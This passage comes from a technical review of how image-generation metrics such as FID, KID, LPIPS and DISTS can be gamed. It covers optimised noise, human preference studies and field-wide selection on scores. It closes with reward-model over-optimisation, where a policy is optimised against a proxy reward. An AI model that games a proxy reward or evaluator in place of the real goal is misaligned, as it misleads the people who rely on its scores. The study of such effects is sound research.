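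The same shortcut can also lower the score when it is used to prepare training photographs. A StyleGAN2 trained on face photographs shrunk by dropping pixels reached an FID of 4.82, compared with 6.21 for one trained on properly shrunk photographs, even though the first model's training photographs were jagged. Parmar and colleagues suggest that proper shrinking preserves more information, which makes the collection harder for the generator to match.

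### Noise with the statistics of photographs

The most extreme attack uses no generator. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of ImageNet photographs as closely as possible. This meant adjusting about 6.3 million pixel values to match about 2.1 million means and covariances.

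The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a set of 512 real photographs not used in the matching.

Both numbers are high because 512 images are far too few for a reliable FID. The noise images also had an advantage, since the optimisation fitted them to the exact statistics used for scoring, whereas the photographs were a random sample. The experiment proves that a set of images can score well without containing any recognisable picture, but not that noise would beat photographs in the usual test with 50,000 images.

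Chen also examined the Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, which many researchers report alongside FID. KID compares more than the mean and covariance. For one feature, with the kernel $(xy+1)^3$, it works out as

$$\mathrm{KID}=3(\Delta m_1)^2+3(\Delta m_2)^2+(\Delta m_3)^2$$

where $\Delta m_k$ is the difference between the two sets in the average of the feature's $k$-th power. The earlier example compared a normally distributed feature with one that is always $+1$ or $-1$. In both cases the averages of the first three powers are 0, 1 and 0, so KID is zero, just like FID. The difference first appears in the fourth power, where the averages are 3 and 1.

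Chen built artificial sets of features that fell into two clusters but had the same mean and covariance as real ones. With 2,500 items per set, FID was 0.003 for the artificial set and 19.5 for a second set of real features. KID was close to zero for both. The artificial features did not come from images, so the result shows a gap in KID's formula but not that KID misses visible artefacts.

In a related test of variety, Chen drew sets of 200 real feature lists, reduced to 128 numbers each, and shrank their variation by different amounts. The set that had lost more variety got the worse FID score in only 27 of 100 comparisons, and the worse KID score in 64. Scoring small samples can therefore reward too little variety, as in the earlier example with two images per batch.

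### Which weakness each attack uses

As discussed earlier, encoders discard information and respond strongly to some patterns that people barely notice, and the Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. The attacks differ in which of these three weaknesses they exploit.

| Attack | What changes | Effect on the pictures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned noise pattern | Pixels, identically in every image | Visible noise | Uneven sensitivity of the encoder |
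| Stress test with Inception Score | The generator, and so the pixels | Artefacts, unnatural colours | Unclear |
| Optimised choice of images | Only the mix of images | No obvious change | Information the encoder discards |
| JPEG compression | Pixels, slightly | Hardly noticeable | Sensitivity to faint patterns |
| Optimised noise images | Pixels, without restriction | Nothing recognisable | Only means and covariances compared |

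Gao and colleagues' noise pattern lowers FID, so the features must respond to it, and it can't strictly be the "blind direction" they call it. A better explanation is that the pattern cancels some of the existing feature error, while the encoder gives too little weight to the damage that people see.

Two further measurements help separate the encoder's weaknesses from those of the Fréchet formula. After optimising their choice of faces, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed a version of KID that is sensitive to differences in every moment of the Inception features. It fell by 88%, even more than FID, so a more thorough comparison of the same features would not have exposed the attack. Chen evaluated the noise images with ZID, a new measure based on how similar individual images are to one another. The noise images scored 17.2, compared with 0.86 for the real photographs, which suggests that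 the features still differed but their mean and covariance did not capture the difference.

The attacks also vary in how easily a generator could learn them during training. Adding one pattern to every picture is simple to learn, whereas the optimised noise images required control over every pixel. A generator whose subjects are not specified, such as StyleGAN2 here, can easily change the mix of pictures. The generators in Yang and colleagues' tests can change it less because each must make 50 pictures for every ImageNet class, but they can still vary the backgrounds and secondary objects.

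Some of these effects may arise without an attacker. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that FastGAN improved its FID by picking up ImageNet features from its pretrained discriminator. The church generator may have learned some compression artefacts from its training photographs, since its images got their best FID when compressed at JPEG quality 87, while the originals were at 75. Neither generator was trained on FID, so these cases show that ordinary training can pick up such patterns, but not how much faster a generator would learn them if the distance were its loss.

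## Experiments with image-by-image feature losses

The attacks described so far all targeted scores for whole sets of images. When a network enlarges, repairs or reconstructs a photograph, each output has its own reference, so the network can't lower the loss by changing how many pictures contain a seat belt. But it can still produce an image that matches the reference's features and looks different. Researchers reported this problem ten years before anyone trained on a Fréchet distance at full scale.

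### Features, a discriminator and pixels

When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their network to rebuild photographs from AlexNet features, the feature loss used AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. On its own, they write, such a loss typically produces high-frequency artefacts, which are fine, noise-like patterns that the photograph doesn't contain. They therefore added two more terms, a discriminator's verdict and a squared pixel error:

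$$L=0.01\,L_{\text{feat}}+100\,L_{\text{adv}}+0.000002\,L_{\text{img}}$$

The weights don't show which term matters most, because $L_{\text{feat}}$ and $L_{\text{img}}$ add up errors over many positions in the image and $L_{\text{adv}}$ does not. To find out what each term contributed, they removed terms and reconstructed photographs from FC6, a late layer.

| Terms in the loss | Reconstructions |
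|---|---|
| Pixels | Blurry |
| Pixels and discriminator | Sharp, but showing objects that were not in the photograph |
| Pixels and features | Very noisy |
| Features and discriminator | Similar to the full loss, but training was more sensitive to its settings |
| All three | Best |

Only the feature loss ties the details to the original photograph, because any natural-looking picture that roughly fits the blurry prediction satisfies both the pixel term and the discriminator. The discriminator suppresses the noise, and the pixel term stabilises the training. The noisy reconstruction in Dosovitskiy and Brox's paper came from a network trained with the pixel term, but the term's weight was evidently too small to prevent the artefacts.

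They also measured errors at this layer, again setting 100% as the average error between two different test images. The network trained on pixels alone had a pixel error of 46% and a feature error of 79%. With all three terms, the pixel error rose to 55% and the feature error fell to 48%. Dosovitskiy and Brox give no errors for the network without a discriminator, so the evidence that its images are noisy comes from the printed pictures.

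Other researchers had managed without a discriminator by comparing features from several layers, including early ones. Dosovitskiy and Brox thought this might work for tasks that allow nearly perfect solutions, such as mild enlargement, but not for extreme enlargement or for reconstruction from features that have lost much of the image. Even in ordinary super-resolution, perceptual losses are central to photorealistic results but also produce unwanted patterns, according to *Enhancing Perceptual Loss with Adversarial Feature Matching for Super-Resolution* (2020).

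### Eleven metrics, four tasks and 25 people

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) ran the most thorough test with human judges in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*. A full-reference metric compares an image with its undistorted original. For each of 17 such metrics, they first changed the pixels of a starting image to bring it closer to the original according to that metric. The starting image was either pure noise or a JPEG-compressed copy of the original.

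All 17 scores improved substantially. With a few metrics, including DISTS, which compares the structure and texture of VGG features, the search recovered the original image. Many of the others produced a picture that looked worse than the starting image, even when the search began from the compressed copy. Ding and colleagues attribute these failures to metrics that map different images to the same internal description. Their examples include DeepIQA and PieAPP, which belong to a group of neural metrics that had achieved state-of-the-art results at predicting human ratings on existing collections.

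They excluded the metrics that did poorly, along with near-duplicates, and trained one network on each of the remaining 11 for each of four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging images fourfold and compressing them to at most 0.25 bits per pixel. They trained every network first on the mean absolute error (MAE) between pixels and then on its assigned metric. Of the 44 networks, 43 scored better on their own metric than any network trained on another metric, so the training had worked as intended.

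Then 25 people looked at pairs of outputs beside the original and chose the better one. The experiment covered 4,400 pairs from 20 test images, with at least five judgements for each pair. People preferred the outputs of networks trained on DISTS and LPIPS for deblurring, enlargement and compression. For noise removal, they preferred those of networks trained on MAE and MS-SSIM, a classic metric that compares image structure at several scales.

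The success of DISTS and LPIPS is strong evidence that feature losses can improve images, because people judged the results rather than another metric. Although the same four researchers had designed DISTS, the participants had no stake in it. But people ranked many of the 11 metrics below MAE, a simple pixel loss. Further training on those metrics produced worse-looking pictures than continuing with MAE, even though the networks scored very well on the metrics themselves.

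The artefacts varied with what each metric compares.

| Metric | What it mainly compares | Typical defect after training |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, MS-SSIM, NLPD | Pixels, or simple transformations of them | Blur |
| FSIM, VSI, GMSD | Strength of local edges | Ringing, or ripples beside edges |
| MAD | Simple statistics of filter responses | White dots |
| VIF | Information shared with the original | Exaggerated contrast |
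| LPIPS, DISTS | VGG features | Leftover noise in smooth areas, when removing noise |

Ding and colleagues attribute the ringing to metrics that rely on edge strength. These metrics give too little weight to other properties, such as brightness, so a network can score well by matching the edge strengths while still distorting the picture.

GMSD can also give a better score to a worse image. It measures how similar the edges are at each position and takes the standard deviation of those similarities, with zero as the best score. If the similarity is 0.4 at all four positions of a tiny image, the standard deviation is zero and the score is perfect. If the similarity is 1 at three positions and 0.9 at the fourth, the image is almost flawless but scores worse, at about 0.04.

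Most of the metrics that failed are hand-designed formulas, so over-optimising a distance can cause artefacts even when no neural network measures it.

### Predicting ratings and guiding training

MS-SSIM predicts existing human ratings far better than MAE does, but Ding and colleagues found no statistically significant gain from training on it in any of the four tasks. LPIPS and DISTS did well both at predicting ratings and as training losses. Outside noise removal, their rankings of the 11 networks correlated with people's rankings at 0.78 or higher, while none of the other nine metrics exceeded 0.60 on any task.

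Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the relationship more directly in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*. They made six metrics by keeping the DISTS formula and changing only the encoder. One of the encoders was an untrained VGG network with random weights. They used rank correlation to measure how well each metric's ratings matched human ratings on four existing collections.

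They then used each metric to train SwinIR, a network that enlarges images fourfold. Each run used absolute pixel error for the first 100,000 steps and the metric for the next 400,000. Four other learned models scored the results from 1 to 100 without using the originals.

| Encoder in the metric | Correlation with human ratings | Average quality, metric alone | Average quality, metric and discriminator |
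|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 59.37 | 61.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 54.37 | 62.12 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.774 | 56.53 | 61.64 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.750 | 57.85 | 61.87 |
| CLIP | 0.701 | 42.04 | 61.99 |
| VGG-16, untrained | 0.638 | 57.99 | 55.71 |

A SwinIR trained on pixel error alone scored 51.98, and the original photographs scored 64.36.

So a metric that predicts human ratings well is not reliably a good training loss. The untrained VGG matched human ratings worst but came second as a training loss without a discriminator. The trained VGG came first in both roles. The rank correlation between the first two columns of numbers is 0.2, or 0.6 without the untrained VGG. Six encoders are too few to determine how strong the relationship is.

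The strength of the untrained encoder is consistent with an earlier result by Dosovitskiy and Brox, who found that a feature loss using an untrained AlexNet preserved the main features of the photographs. Training an enlarging network requires less of a metric than predicting ratings, which requires it to rank blur, noise and compression roughly as people do. In training, the metric only needs to push each output towards its reference, and random filters can detect that an edge is missing or in the wrong place.

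CLIP is the clearest failure. SwinIR had already been trained on pixel error before training on CLIP began, yet it ended about ten points below the version trained on pixel error alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that transformer encoders tended to add elongated streaks to fine textures. However, SigLIP, which like CLIP learned from pictures with text, was one of the better training encoders in Yang and colleagues' Fréchet experiments. An encoder that works well for comparing whole sets of images may therefore be a poor choice for restoring the details of a single image.

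The result also depends on how the features are compared. In *Projected Distribution Loss for Image Enhancement*, Delbracio, Talebi and Milanfar (2020) report that measuring the size of the difference between two images' features limits how much detail an enhancement network invents. They compared the distributions of the features instead.

### Checkerboards and the scores that missed them

SwinIR also produced checkerboard patterns when trained on the VGG version of the metric. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built their metrics to be injective, which means that no two different images have exactly the same features, so the checkerboards must have changed the features. Lost information in the encoder, which researchers often blame for such artefacts, therefore can't be the whole explanation. More likely, the metric gave the pattern too little weight for training to remove it.

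Adding a pixel loss made little difference to the checkerboards, although its weight was only a hundredth of the metric's. A discriminator removed most of them and brought the average scores for the five trained encoders within half a point of one another, so the choice of metric hardly mattered any more.

However, the discriminators did not become good general measures of quality. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues reused them as the starting point for new quality metrics, the results were much worse than with encoders trained on ImageNet and, for two of the three architectures, only slightly better than with random weights. A network can learn to detect the artefacts of one generator without learning to recognise blur, noise and compression in general.

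No people rated the images in this study, and the four scoring models gave conflicting results on the discriminator's effect. For the VGG metric, adding the discriminator raised the average score by 2.43 points, mostly because the LIQE score rose from 58.30 to 66.76. The DeQA score was 64.04 for the network prone to checkerboards and 62.04 for the one with a discriminator. The original photographs scored 64.96 on DeQA, only slightly above the outputs with checkerboards. LIQE also has a problem, since it scored several of the enlarged sets above the originals.

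The ranking of encoders depends on these scoring models and might change if people did the rating. The evidence is stronger that an untrained encoder can be a better training loss than ResNet-50, because that result holds under all four models.

### Encoders trained to resist faint patterns

An encoder's oversensitivity to faint patterns could also explain the artefacts. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, note that metrics such as LPIPS, like the networks inside them, are vulnerable to adversarial examples. If a generator lowers its feature loss by adding such faint patterns, training it with an encoder that has learned to resist them should give cleaner images.

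Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2022), in *Evaluating Robust Perceptual Losses for Image Reconstruction*, tested this prediction on super-resolution. They replaced the ordinary encoder in the perceptual loss with one trained on adversarial examples, which they expected to be closer to human perception. But the networks trained with this robust encoder tended to produce more artefacts.

This result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which oversensitivity is the main cause of the artefacts. If that were true, reducing oversensitivity should have reduced the artefacts, but in this experiment it increased them.

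The original idea also has a logical problem. Uelwer and colleagues define adversarial examples as imperceptible to people, but the artefacts are visible. Imperceptible patterns could explain why a feature loss keeps falling while the picture looks the same, but not, by themselves, why it looks worse. For the picture to look worse, the patterns would have to grow until they became visible, or training would have to change something else in the image.

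Robust training might increase artefacts because the encoder's sensitivity to fine patterns also protects against them. As in the earlier example of two errors that add up to 1, suppose that the network can remove a share $t$ of a blur error of 1 only by adding a fine pattern of strength $t$. If the encoder responds to blur with sensitivity 1 and to the pattern with sensitivity $s$, through separate features, the loss is

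$$L(t)=(1-t)^2+s^2t^2,\qquad\text{lowest at}\qquad t=\frac{1}{1+s^2}$$

| Sensitivity to the pattern, $s$ | Strength of the pattern after training | Remaining blur |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When training has made an encoder insensitive to fine patterns, the loss barely penalises the generator for producing them. In this example, lowering the encoder's sensitivity from 3 to 1/3 makes the pattern nine times as strong.

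High sensitivity does harm when the pattern and the blur affect the same feature, because a little of the pattern can cancel the blur's feature error. Robust training would make this cancellation less effective, so it can reduce one source of artefacts while increasing another. The net effect depends on the encoder and the task. This is consistent with Jacobsen's finding that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to changes in what a picture shows.

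The result is harder to reconcile with Feather and colleagues' finding that people recognised more metamers from adversarially trained networks. But a metamer only has to be recognisable, so a picture of a dog covered in a fine grid would pass, while an enlarged photograph with the same grid would count as a failure.

It is uncertain how far the results of the robust-encoder test generalise, because it covers only one task and Uelwer and colleagues found no reliable way to quantify the artefacts they saw. Robust encoders also differ from ordinary ones in more than their resistance to attack, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the artefacts. It does show that making an encoder robust doesn't reliably prevent them.

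### Why consistency models gave up LPIPS

LPIPS also became a common loss for fast generators, which are trained to match a network's output instead of a photograph. In progressive distillation, a generator learns to reproduce in fewer steps what a slower one produces. *Improved Techniques for Training Consistency Models* (Song and Dhariwal, 2023) lists results with and without LPIPS for 64×64 ImageNet images.

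| Sampling steps | FID without LPIPS | FID with LPIPS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.39 | 7.88 | −49% |
| 2 | 8.95 | 5.74 | −36% |
| 4 | 6.77 | 4.92 | −27% |

The benefit was largest with a single step, which leaves the least opportunity to correct the averaging caused by a pixel loss. Other settings may also have differed between the two versions, so LPIPS may not account for the entire change.

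A consistency model, another kind of fast generator, learns to turn any noisy version of a photograph directly into a clean image. In the variant called consistency training, the network receives the same photograph $x$ with the same noise $z$ at two neighbouring strengths, and the loss compares its two outputs:

$$d\big(f_\theta(x+\sigma_{i+1}z),\;f_{\theta^-}(x+\sigma_i z)\big)$$

The output from the less noisy version is the reference, and no gradient passes through it. By design, the network returns its input unchanged at the lowest noise level, which anchors its outputs at all the other levels to real photographs. The first consistency models used LPIPS for the distance $d$.

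Song and Dhariwal replaced LPIPS because of concerns about evaluation and computation, rather than artefacts. The encoder in LPIPS and the Inception network in FID are both trained on ImageNet, so a generator trained on LPIPS may pick up ImageNet features that lower its FID without improving its pictures. Passing gradients through an additional network also increases the computation needed for training.

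At first the replacement cost them quality. Changes to the weighting of noise levels, the network's handling of noise and the way it produced its references allowed squared pixel error to match the original LPIPS results on CIFAR-10. But LPIPS benefited from the same changes and stayed well ahead. Song and Dhariwal then switched to the pseudo-Huber loss, which is still measured in pixels:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\lVert x-y\rVert_2^2+c^2}-c$$

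The pseudo-Huber loss behaves like squared error for small errors but penalises large ones much less. With $c=0.03$, the setting used for CIFAR-10, increasing the distance between two images from 0.3 to 3 multiplies the loss by about 11, compared with 100 for squared error. A few badly predicted images therefore disturb the training less. The pseudo-Huber loss overtook LPIPS once training also divided the noise range into many more levels, up to 1,280 instead of 150.

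Closely spaced noise levels may also help a pixel loss avoid blur. In the ideal version of the method, each noisy image corresponds to exactly one clean image, so the network has nothing to average. Narrower gaps between neighbouring levels bring the training closer to this ideal.

With all the changes together, the one-step FID fell from 8.70 to 2.83 on CIFAR-10 and from 13.0 to 4.02 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, recall rose from 0.47 to 0.63 while precision stayed about the same, so much of the gain was in variety. The comparison of losses relies on FID, which Song and Dhariwal suspected of favouring LPIPS. The pixel loss's better score is therefore more convincing, although they did not ask people to compare the pictures.

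A later fast generator went back to a feature loss. *Directly Denoising Diffusion Models* (2024) puts LPIPS inside the pseudo-Huber formula:

$$\text{Pseudo-LPIPS}=\sqrt{\text{LPIPS}+c^2}-c$$

The paper claims that this version matches human judgements better than squared pixel error or the pseudo-Huber loss does. Any such advantage must come from LPIPS itself, because the new value rises whenever LPIPS rises and so ranks copies of an original in the same order. The formula does change the gradient, multiplying it by $1/(2\sqrt{\text{LPIPS}+c^2})$. Images already close to their references therefore influence training more, relative to distant ones, than they would under plain LPIPS.

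## Human judgements and published benchmark results

Whether a picture looks better or worse is for people to judge, but most of the scores so far come from other networks. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 25 people judged restored photographs, each shown beside its original. A generator that starts from noise has no original to match, so researchers have to ask people a looser question, such as which of two sets of pictures looks more realistic.

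### Votes before and after post-training

Yang and colleagues ran the human study closest to the question. Their one-step generators had beaten strong many-step ones on FDr6, and they wanted to check whether the pictures really looked better or whether this broader score could still be gamed in training.

Each voter saw two 3 by 3 grids of unselected pictures from the same ImageNet class and chose the grid with higher visual fidelity, or declared a tie. The voting page hid the source of each grid and randomised which side it appeared on. Some trials compared a post-trained generator with its original version, using the same starting noise for both, and others compared a generator with real validation photographs. After discarding incomplete and invalid responses, Yang and colleagues had 2,929 votes from 17 participants.

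A generator's preference score is the percentage of trials it wins plus half the percentage it ties. A generator that wins 45% of its trials, ties 30% and loses 25% scores $45+30/2=60\%$. A score of 50% can mean either that voters saw no difference or that they disagreed about which grid was better.

Voters preferred the post-trained generators to the originals in all three families (pMF, iMF and JiT). The JiT result is the most striking, because the one-step version beat an original that used far more computation for each picture. Each generator ran at the settings that gave its best FID, which for the original JiT means many steps. Gao and colleagues had pointed to visible artefacts in pictures from a JiT generator trained with FD-loss. Such artefacts may well be there, but voters still preferred a JiT generator trained this way to its original.

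Voters preferred the newly trained generators to the originals, even though precision, the standard numerical measure of fidelity, was slightly lower after training. It fell for all nine generators that Yang and colleagues trained in this way (from 0.80 to 0.77 for pMF-H, for example).

Voters chose real photographs more often than images from any of the generators. The post-trained pMF-H did best against the photographs but still lost, even though its FID of 0.77 is less than half their 1.68.

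The study has a large gap, however, because it included no generator post-trained on Inception alone, the case in which Gao and colleagues saw one score improve while another got worse. Every post-trained generator in the study had trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE together. For pMF-H, the held-out score FDr3 fell by 56% with all three encoders but by only 21% with Inception alone. The votes are good evidence that post-training on a Fréchet distance can improve pictures, but they don't settle whether the Inception-only pictures look worse.

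The only human judgements on that point are the researchers' own impressions. Yang and colleagues preferred the Inception-trained pMF-B to the original, but did not consider it necessarily better than some other generators with a worse FID, around 1.0 to 1.5. Gao and colleagues did not run a human study, and support their claims about artefacts with printed samples and scores from other encoders. Neither group ran a direct test, which would show people pictures made from the same noise at successive points in one Inception-only run.

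If the votes were divided evenly among the six pairings, each pairing received about 490, which gives a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. This margin assumes independent votes, but each participant cast 172 on average, so the tastes of a few people could shift the result. Participants were also asked only about fidelity, so a generator that made nine excellent but nearly identical images of a dog could still have won.

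Choosing each generator's settings by FID may also have affected the comparison. One setting, guidance, controls how strongly the generator pushes a picture towards its class, and stronger guidance usually reduces variety. People shown one grid at a time might prefer stronger guidance than the level that gives the best FID, so the originals may not have appeared at their best.

### A pretrained discriminator on ten collections

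FID and people had earlier disagreed about a GAN that never had FID in its loss. In *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021) gave the discriminator features from a pretrained network. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues later examined a version in which this network was EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and the generator was FastGAN. The generator's gradient therefore passed through ImageNet features, as it does in training on FID.

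Sauer and colleagues asked people to judge fidelity and diversity on ten collections of pictures. The table gives the percentage of choices each source received.

| Source | Human faces, fidelity | Human faces, diversity | Animal faces, fidelity | All ten collections, fidelity | All ten collections, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 32 | 24 | 4 | 15 | 14 |
| FastGAN | 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
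| Projected GAN | 5 | 12 | 55 | 25 | 27 |
| Real pictures | 61 | 60 | 34 | 54 | 52 |

When judging the fidelity of generated human faces, people chose StyleGAN2-ADA more than six times as often as Projected GAN, even though Projected GAN's pretrained discriminator had given it a much better FID.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues followed this up by comparing a Projected FastGAN with a StyleGAN2 that had roughly the same FID and similar recall. In unselected samples, the FastGAN faces had far more distortions. StyleGAN2 also had a much better Fréchet distance when it was computed with CLIP. They concluded that the FastGAN's FID was lower than it should have been, probably because training against its discriminator had led it to reproduce the ImageNet objects in the training photographs. The researchers inspected the images themselves and did not hold a new vote, but their findings agree with the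 earlier votes.

This failure was far from general. Overall, across the ten collections, people chose Projected GAN more often than StyleGAN2-ADA, and it was ahead for fidelity on six of them. On animal faces, people even chose it more often than real pictures. ImageNet has many animal classes and none for human faces, which might explain the contrast. But Projected GAN was also well ahead on Pokémon and on CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn blocks and balls, and neither looks much like ImageNet.

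Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training*, found no such conflict. They used pretrained networks to help fine-tune StyleGAN2-ADA on 1,000 pictures from each collection. Fifty people per collection saw pairs of pictures for six seconds and picked the more realistic one. They preferred the fine-tuned generator's pictures in 53.8% of choices for human faces, 60.5% for churches and 63.5% for cats, so the gain was again smallest for faces. FID also improved.

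These results fit a rule of thumb from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, based partly on conversations with people who had trained over 10,000 generative models. They consider FID reliable for following a single training run or tuning its settings, but less reliable for comparing different architectures or training methods, because one of them may be better at reproducing details that only Inception is sensitive to. Kumari and colleagues kept the same generator design, and FID agreed with human judgements. Post-training on FID also keeps the design, but it changes the training method to one that rewards reproducing such details.

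### One face generator at 24 stages

Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond FID* that comparisons of FID with human judgement have often used one to three raters or have not given the number. They recruited 20 participants and tested a single GAN at 24 points in its training, with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68. The participants saw 30 faces from each point, mixed with 720 real photographs. Each face appeared for about a third of a second, and the participant then pressed a key for "real" or "fake".

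People judged more faces to be real when FID was lower. In the fitted model, each additional FID point lowered the odds of a "real" answer by about 27%, so a face that people would call real 50% of the time would drop to about 42%. The model assigned photographs an FID of zero, so the slope partly reflects the difference between photographs and generated faces. People also took longer to call a face fake when it came from a later, better stage. Participants' answers varied a lot, with an agreement coefficient of only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

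This is solid evidence that FID can track large improvements in one generator, but weaker evidence for FID in particular, because Nierula and colleagues kept only the stages at which FID had reached a new low. Any number that falls steadily during training would have ordered the stages the same way. Stages at which FID rose while the faces improved, or fell back after the faces had got worse, could not appear as exceptions.

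Nierula and colleagues then looked at faces on which human judgements and FID disagreed. Badly drawn glasses made people reject faces from stages with a low FID, while well-drawn glasses made faces from stages with a higher FID more convincing. Unnatural skin texture and small faults around the eyes had similar effects. They conclude that FID systematically misses such local faults.

The examples alone don't prove that FID misses defects in glasses or skin. The score given for each face was the FID of its stage, and a stage with a good FID can still produce an occasional face with crooked glasses. Testing whether FID misses these defects would require altering the glasses or skin in every picture and recomputing it.

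Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did a rougher version of that test. They used their heat maps to divide face pictures into equal areas of high and low importance to FID, then added noise to one or the other. Noise in the important areas raised FID more. Those areas usually lay outside the face, so damage to skin probably raises FID less than damage to the background. This supports Nierula and colleagues' conclusion.

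Nierula and colleagues report that people rated high-quality synthetic faces as more real, on average, than actual photographs, whereas photographs did better in Yang and colleagues' study. The two studies used different pictures and viewing conditions. Yang and colleagues' voters could enlarge a picture and take their time over it. Generated pictures can therefore look real at a glance but not on closer inspection, so whether people can tell them from photographs depends on how long they have to look.

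### Scores below those of real photographs

FID and other common metrics have also underrated the realism of diffusion models relative to people's ratings. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) found this in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, which compared 17 metrics with human judgements across many generators. They traced much of the problem to the encoder and recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2. The diffusion models had not been trained on FID, so the error did not come from optimising the score.

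Oddly, some generators now score better on ImageNet than real photographs do. In Yang and colleagues' main comparison, twelve published generators have a lower FID than the validation photographs, which score 1.68, and none of the twelve was trained with FID as its loss. Five of them appear below, with FDr3 scores from Gao and colleagues.

| Images | FID | FDr6 | FDr3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
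| Drift-L, pixel version | 1.43 | 10.51 | 11.18 |
| LightningDiT | 1.42 | 4.57 | 5.02 |
| DDT-XL | 1.26 | 5.70 | 6.38 |
| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 3.26 | 3.92 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 3.57 | 3.35 |

Drift-L and LightningDiT have almost the same FID, but Drift-L is more than twice as far from the training photographs as LightningDiT on both broader scores. Yang and colleagues say that pictures from recent generators are still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

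Differences in software could explain some published scores but not these, because Yang and colleagues made 50,000 new pictures with each generator and scored them all in the same way. Scores from different papers are harder to compare. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured the same StyleGAN2 face generator with two common versions of Inception and got FIDs of 5.30 and 3.69. Using 5,000 real and 5,000 generated pictures instead of 50,000 of each raised the first figure to 11.65. A ranking that combines scores from different papers can therefore easily be wrong.

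A score below 1.68, the validation photographs' own score, does not by itself prove that FID is broken. These scores measure distance to the training photographs, which the generators learned from. Each set scored contains 50,000 pictures, so chance should add roughly the same amount to each score. Since some generated sets have scored as low as 0.72, a good part of the 1.68 probably comes from a systematic difference between the training and validation photographs. A generator could then score lower than the validation set by being faithful to its training set, without exploiting a flaw in FID.

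A generator that copied its training photographs would have an excellent FID. Stein and colleagues looked for such copying and found that generators memorise pictures from small, simple datasets such as CIFAR-10, but not necessarily from ImageNet.

The post-trained pMF-H had an FID far below 1.68 (lower is better) but still lost to photographs in a direct vote, so an FID of 1.68 does not mean that generated images look as real as photographs.

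### Years of selection by one score

For nearly a decade, researchers have kept the designs and settings that lowered FID and built on them. Yang and colleagues compare this to the whole field indirectly performing "gradient descent" on the score. A long series of choices can lower FID much further than a single choice, because each team starts from the previous best design and tries new variations on it.

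Suppose a team trains 20 variants of a generator and keeps the one with the lowest FID. Their FIDs differ for two unrelated reasons, one that people can see and one that they can't, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The best variant will beat the average by about 0.26 points, and on average half of that gain will be visible. After five such rounds, FID will have fallen by about 1.3 points. The pictures will have improved visibly in every round, but these improvements will account for only half of the total fall in FID.

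Now suppose visible improvements become harder to find, so that their standard deviation shrinks to 0.02 while the other stays at 0.1. The best of 20 still gains about 0.19 points, but the visible share is

$$\frac{0.02^2}{0.02^2+0.1^2}\approx 4\%$$

The score keeps falling almost as fast as before, but the pictures hardly change. Training on the score can lead to the same result much faster. Selection would make the pictures worse only if the variants with the largest invisible gains in score tended to look worse.

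The published results are consistent with this account, but also with a simpler one. FID may always have had the same errors, which did not matter while generators' FIDs were far apart. An error of 0.3 points can reverse the order of two generators with FIDs of 1.42 and 1.26, but not of two with FIDs of 20 and 10. Agreement between FID and human judgements would then decline as generators improved, even if nobody had used FID to choose between them.

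There were other influences too. At least six of the twelve generators below 1.68 learned from the features of pretrained encoders during ordinary training, so they may have picked up details that suit such encoders, as the FastGAN seems to have done. To separate these causes, people would have to judge both these generators and a comparison group, such as generators that teams developed over the same years without looking at FID. No such group exists, because nearly everyone reported FID.

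## The same pattern in reward models and other learned evaluators

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often train a network, called a reward model, to predict them and then optimise for the votes it predicts. The clearest measurements of proxy over-optimisation come from reward models for text, and similar models now guide the training of many image generators.

### Learning a score from votes

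A reward model takes a prompt and an answer, which may be a text or an image, and outputs a single number $r$. It learns from comparisons in which someone saw two answers and picked the better one. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so the scale has no natural zero and no maximum.

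Like a reward model, LPIPS learned from choices between two images, but it needs a reference image to compare each output with. A reward model needs no reference, so it can score a picture that a generator made from noise and a prompt.

### A gold model in place of people

Testing how far a reward model can be trusted requires measuring people's preferences at many stages of the optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided that expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers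 against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

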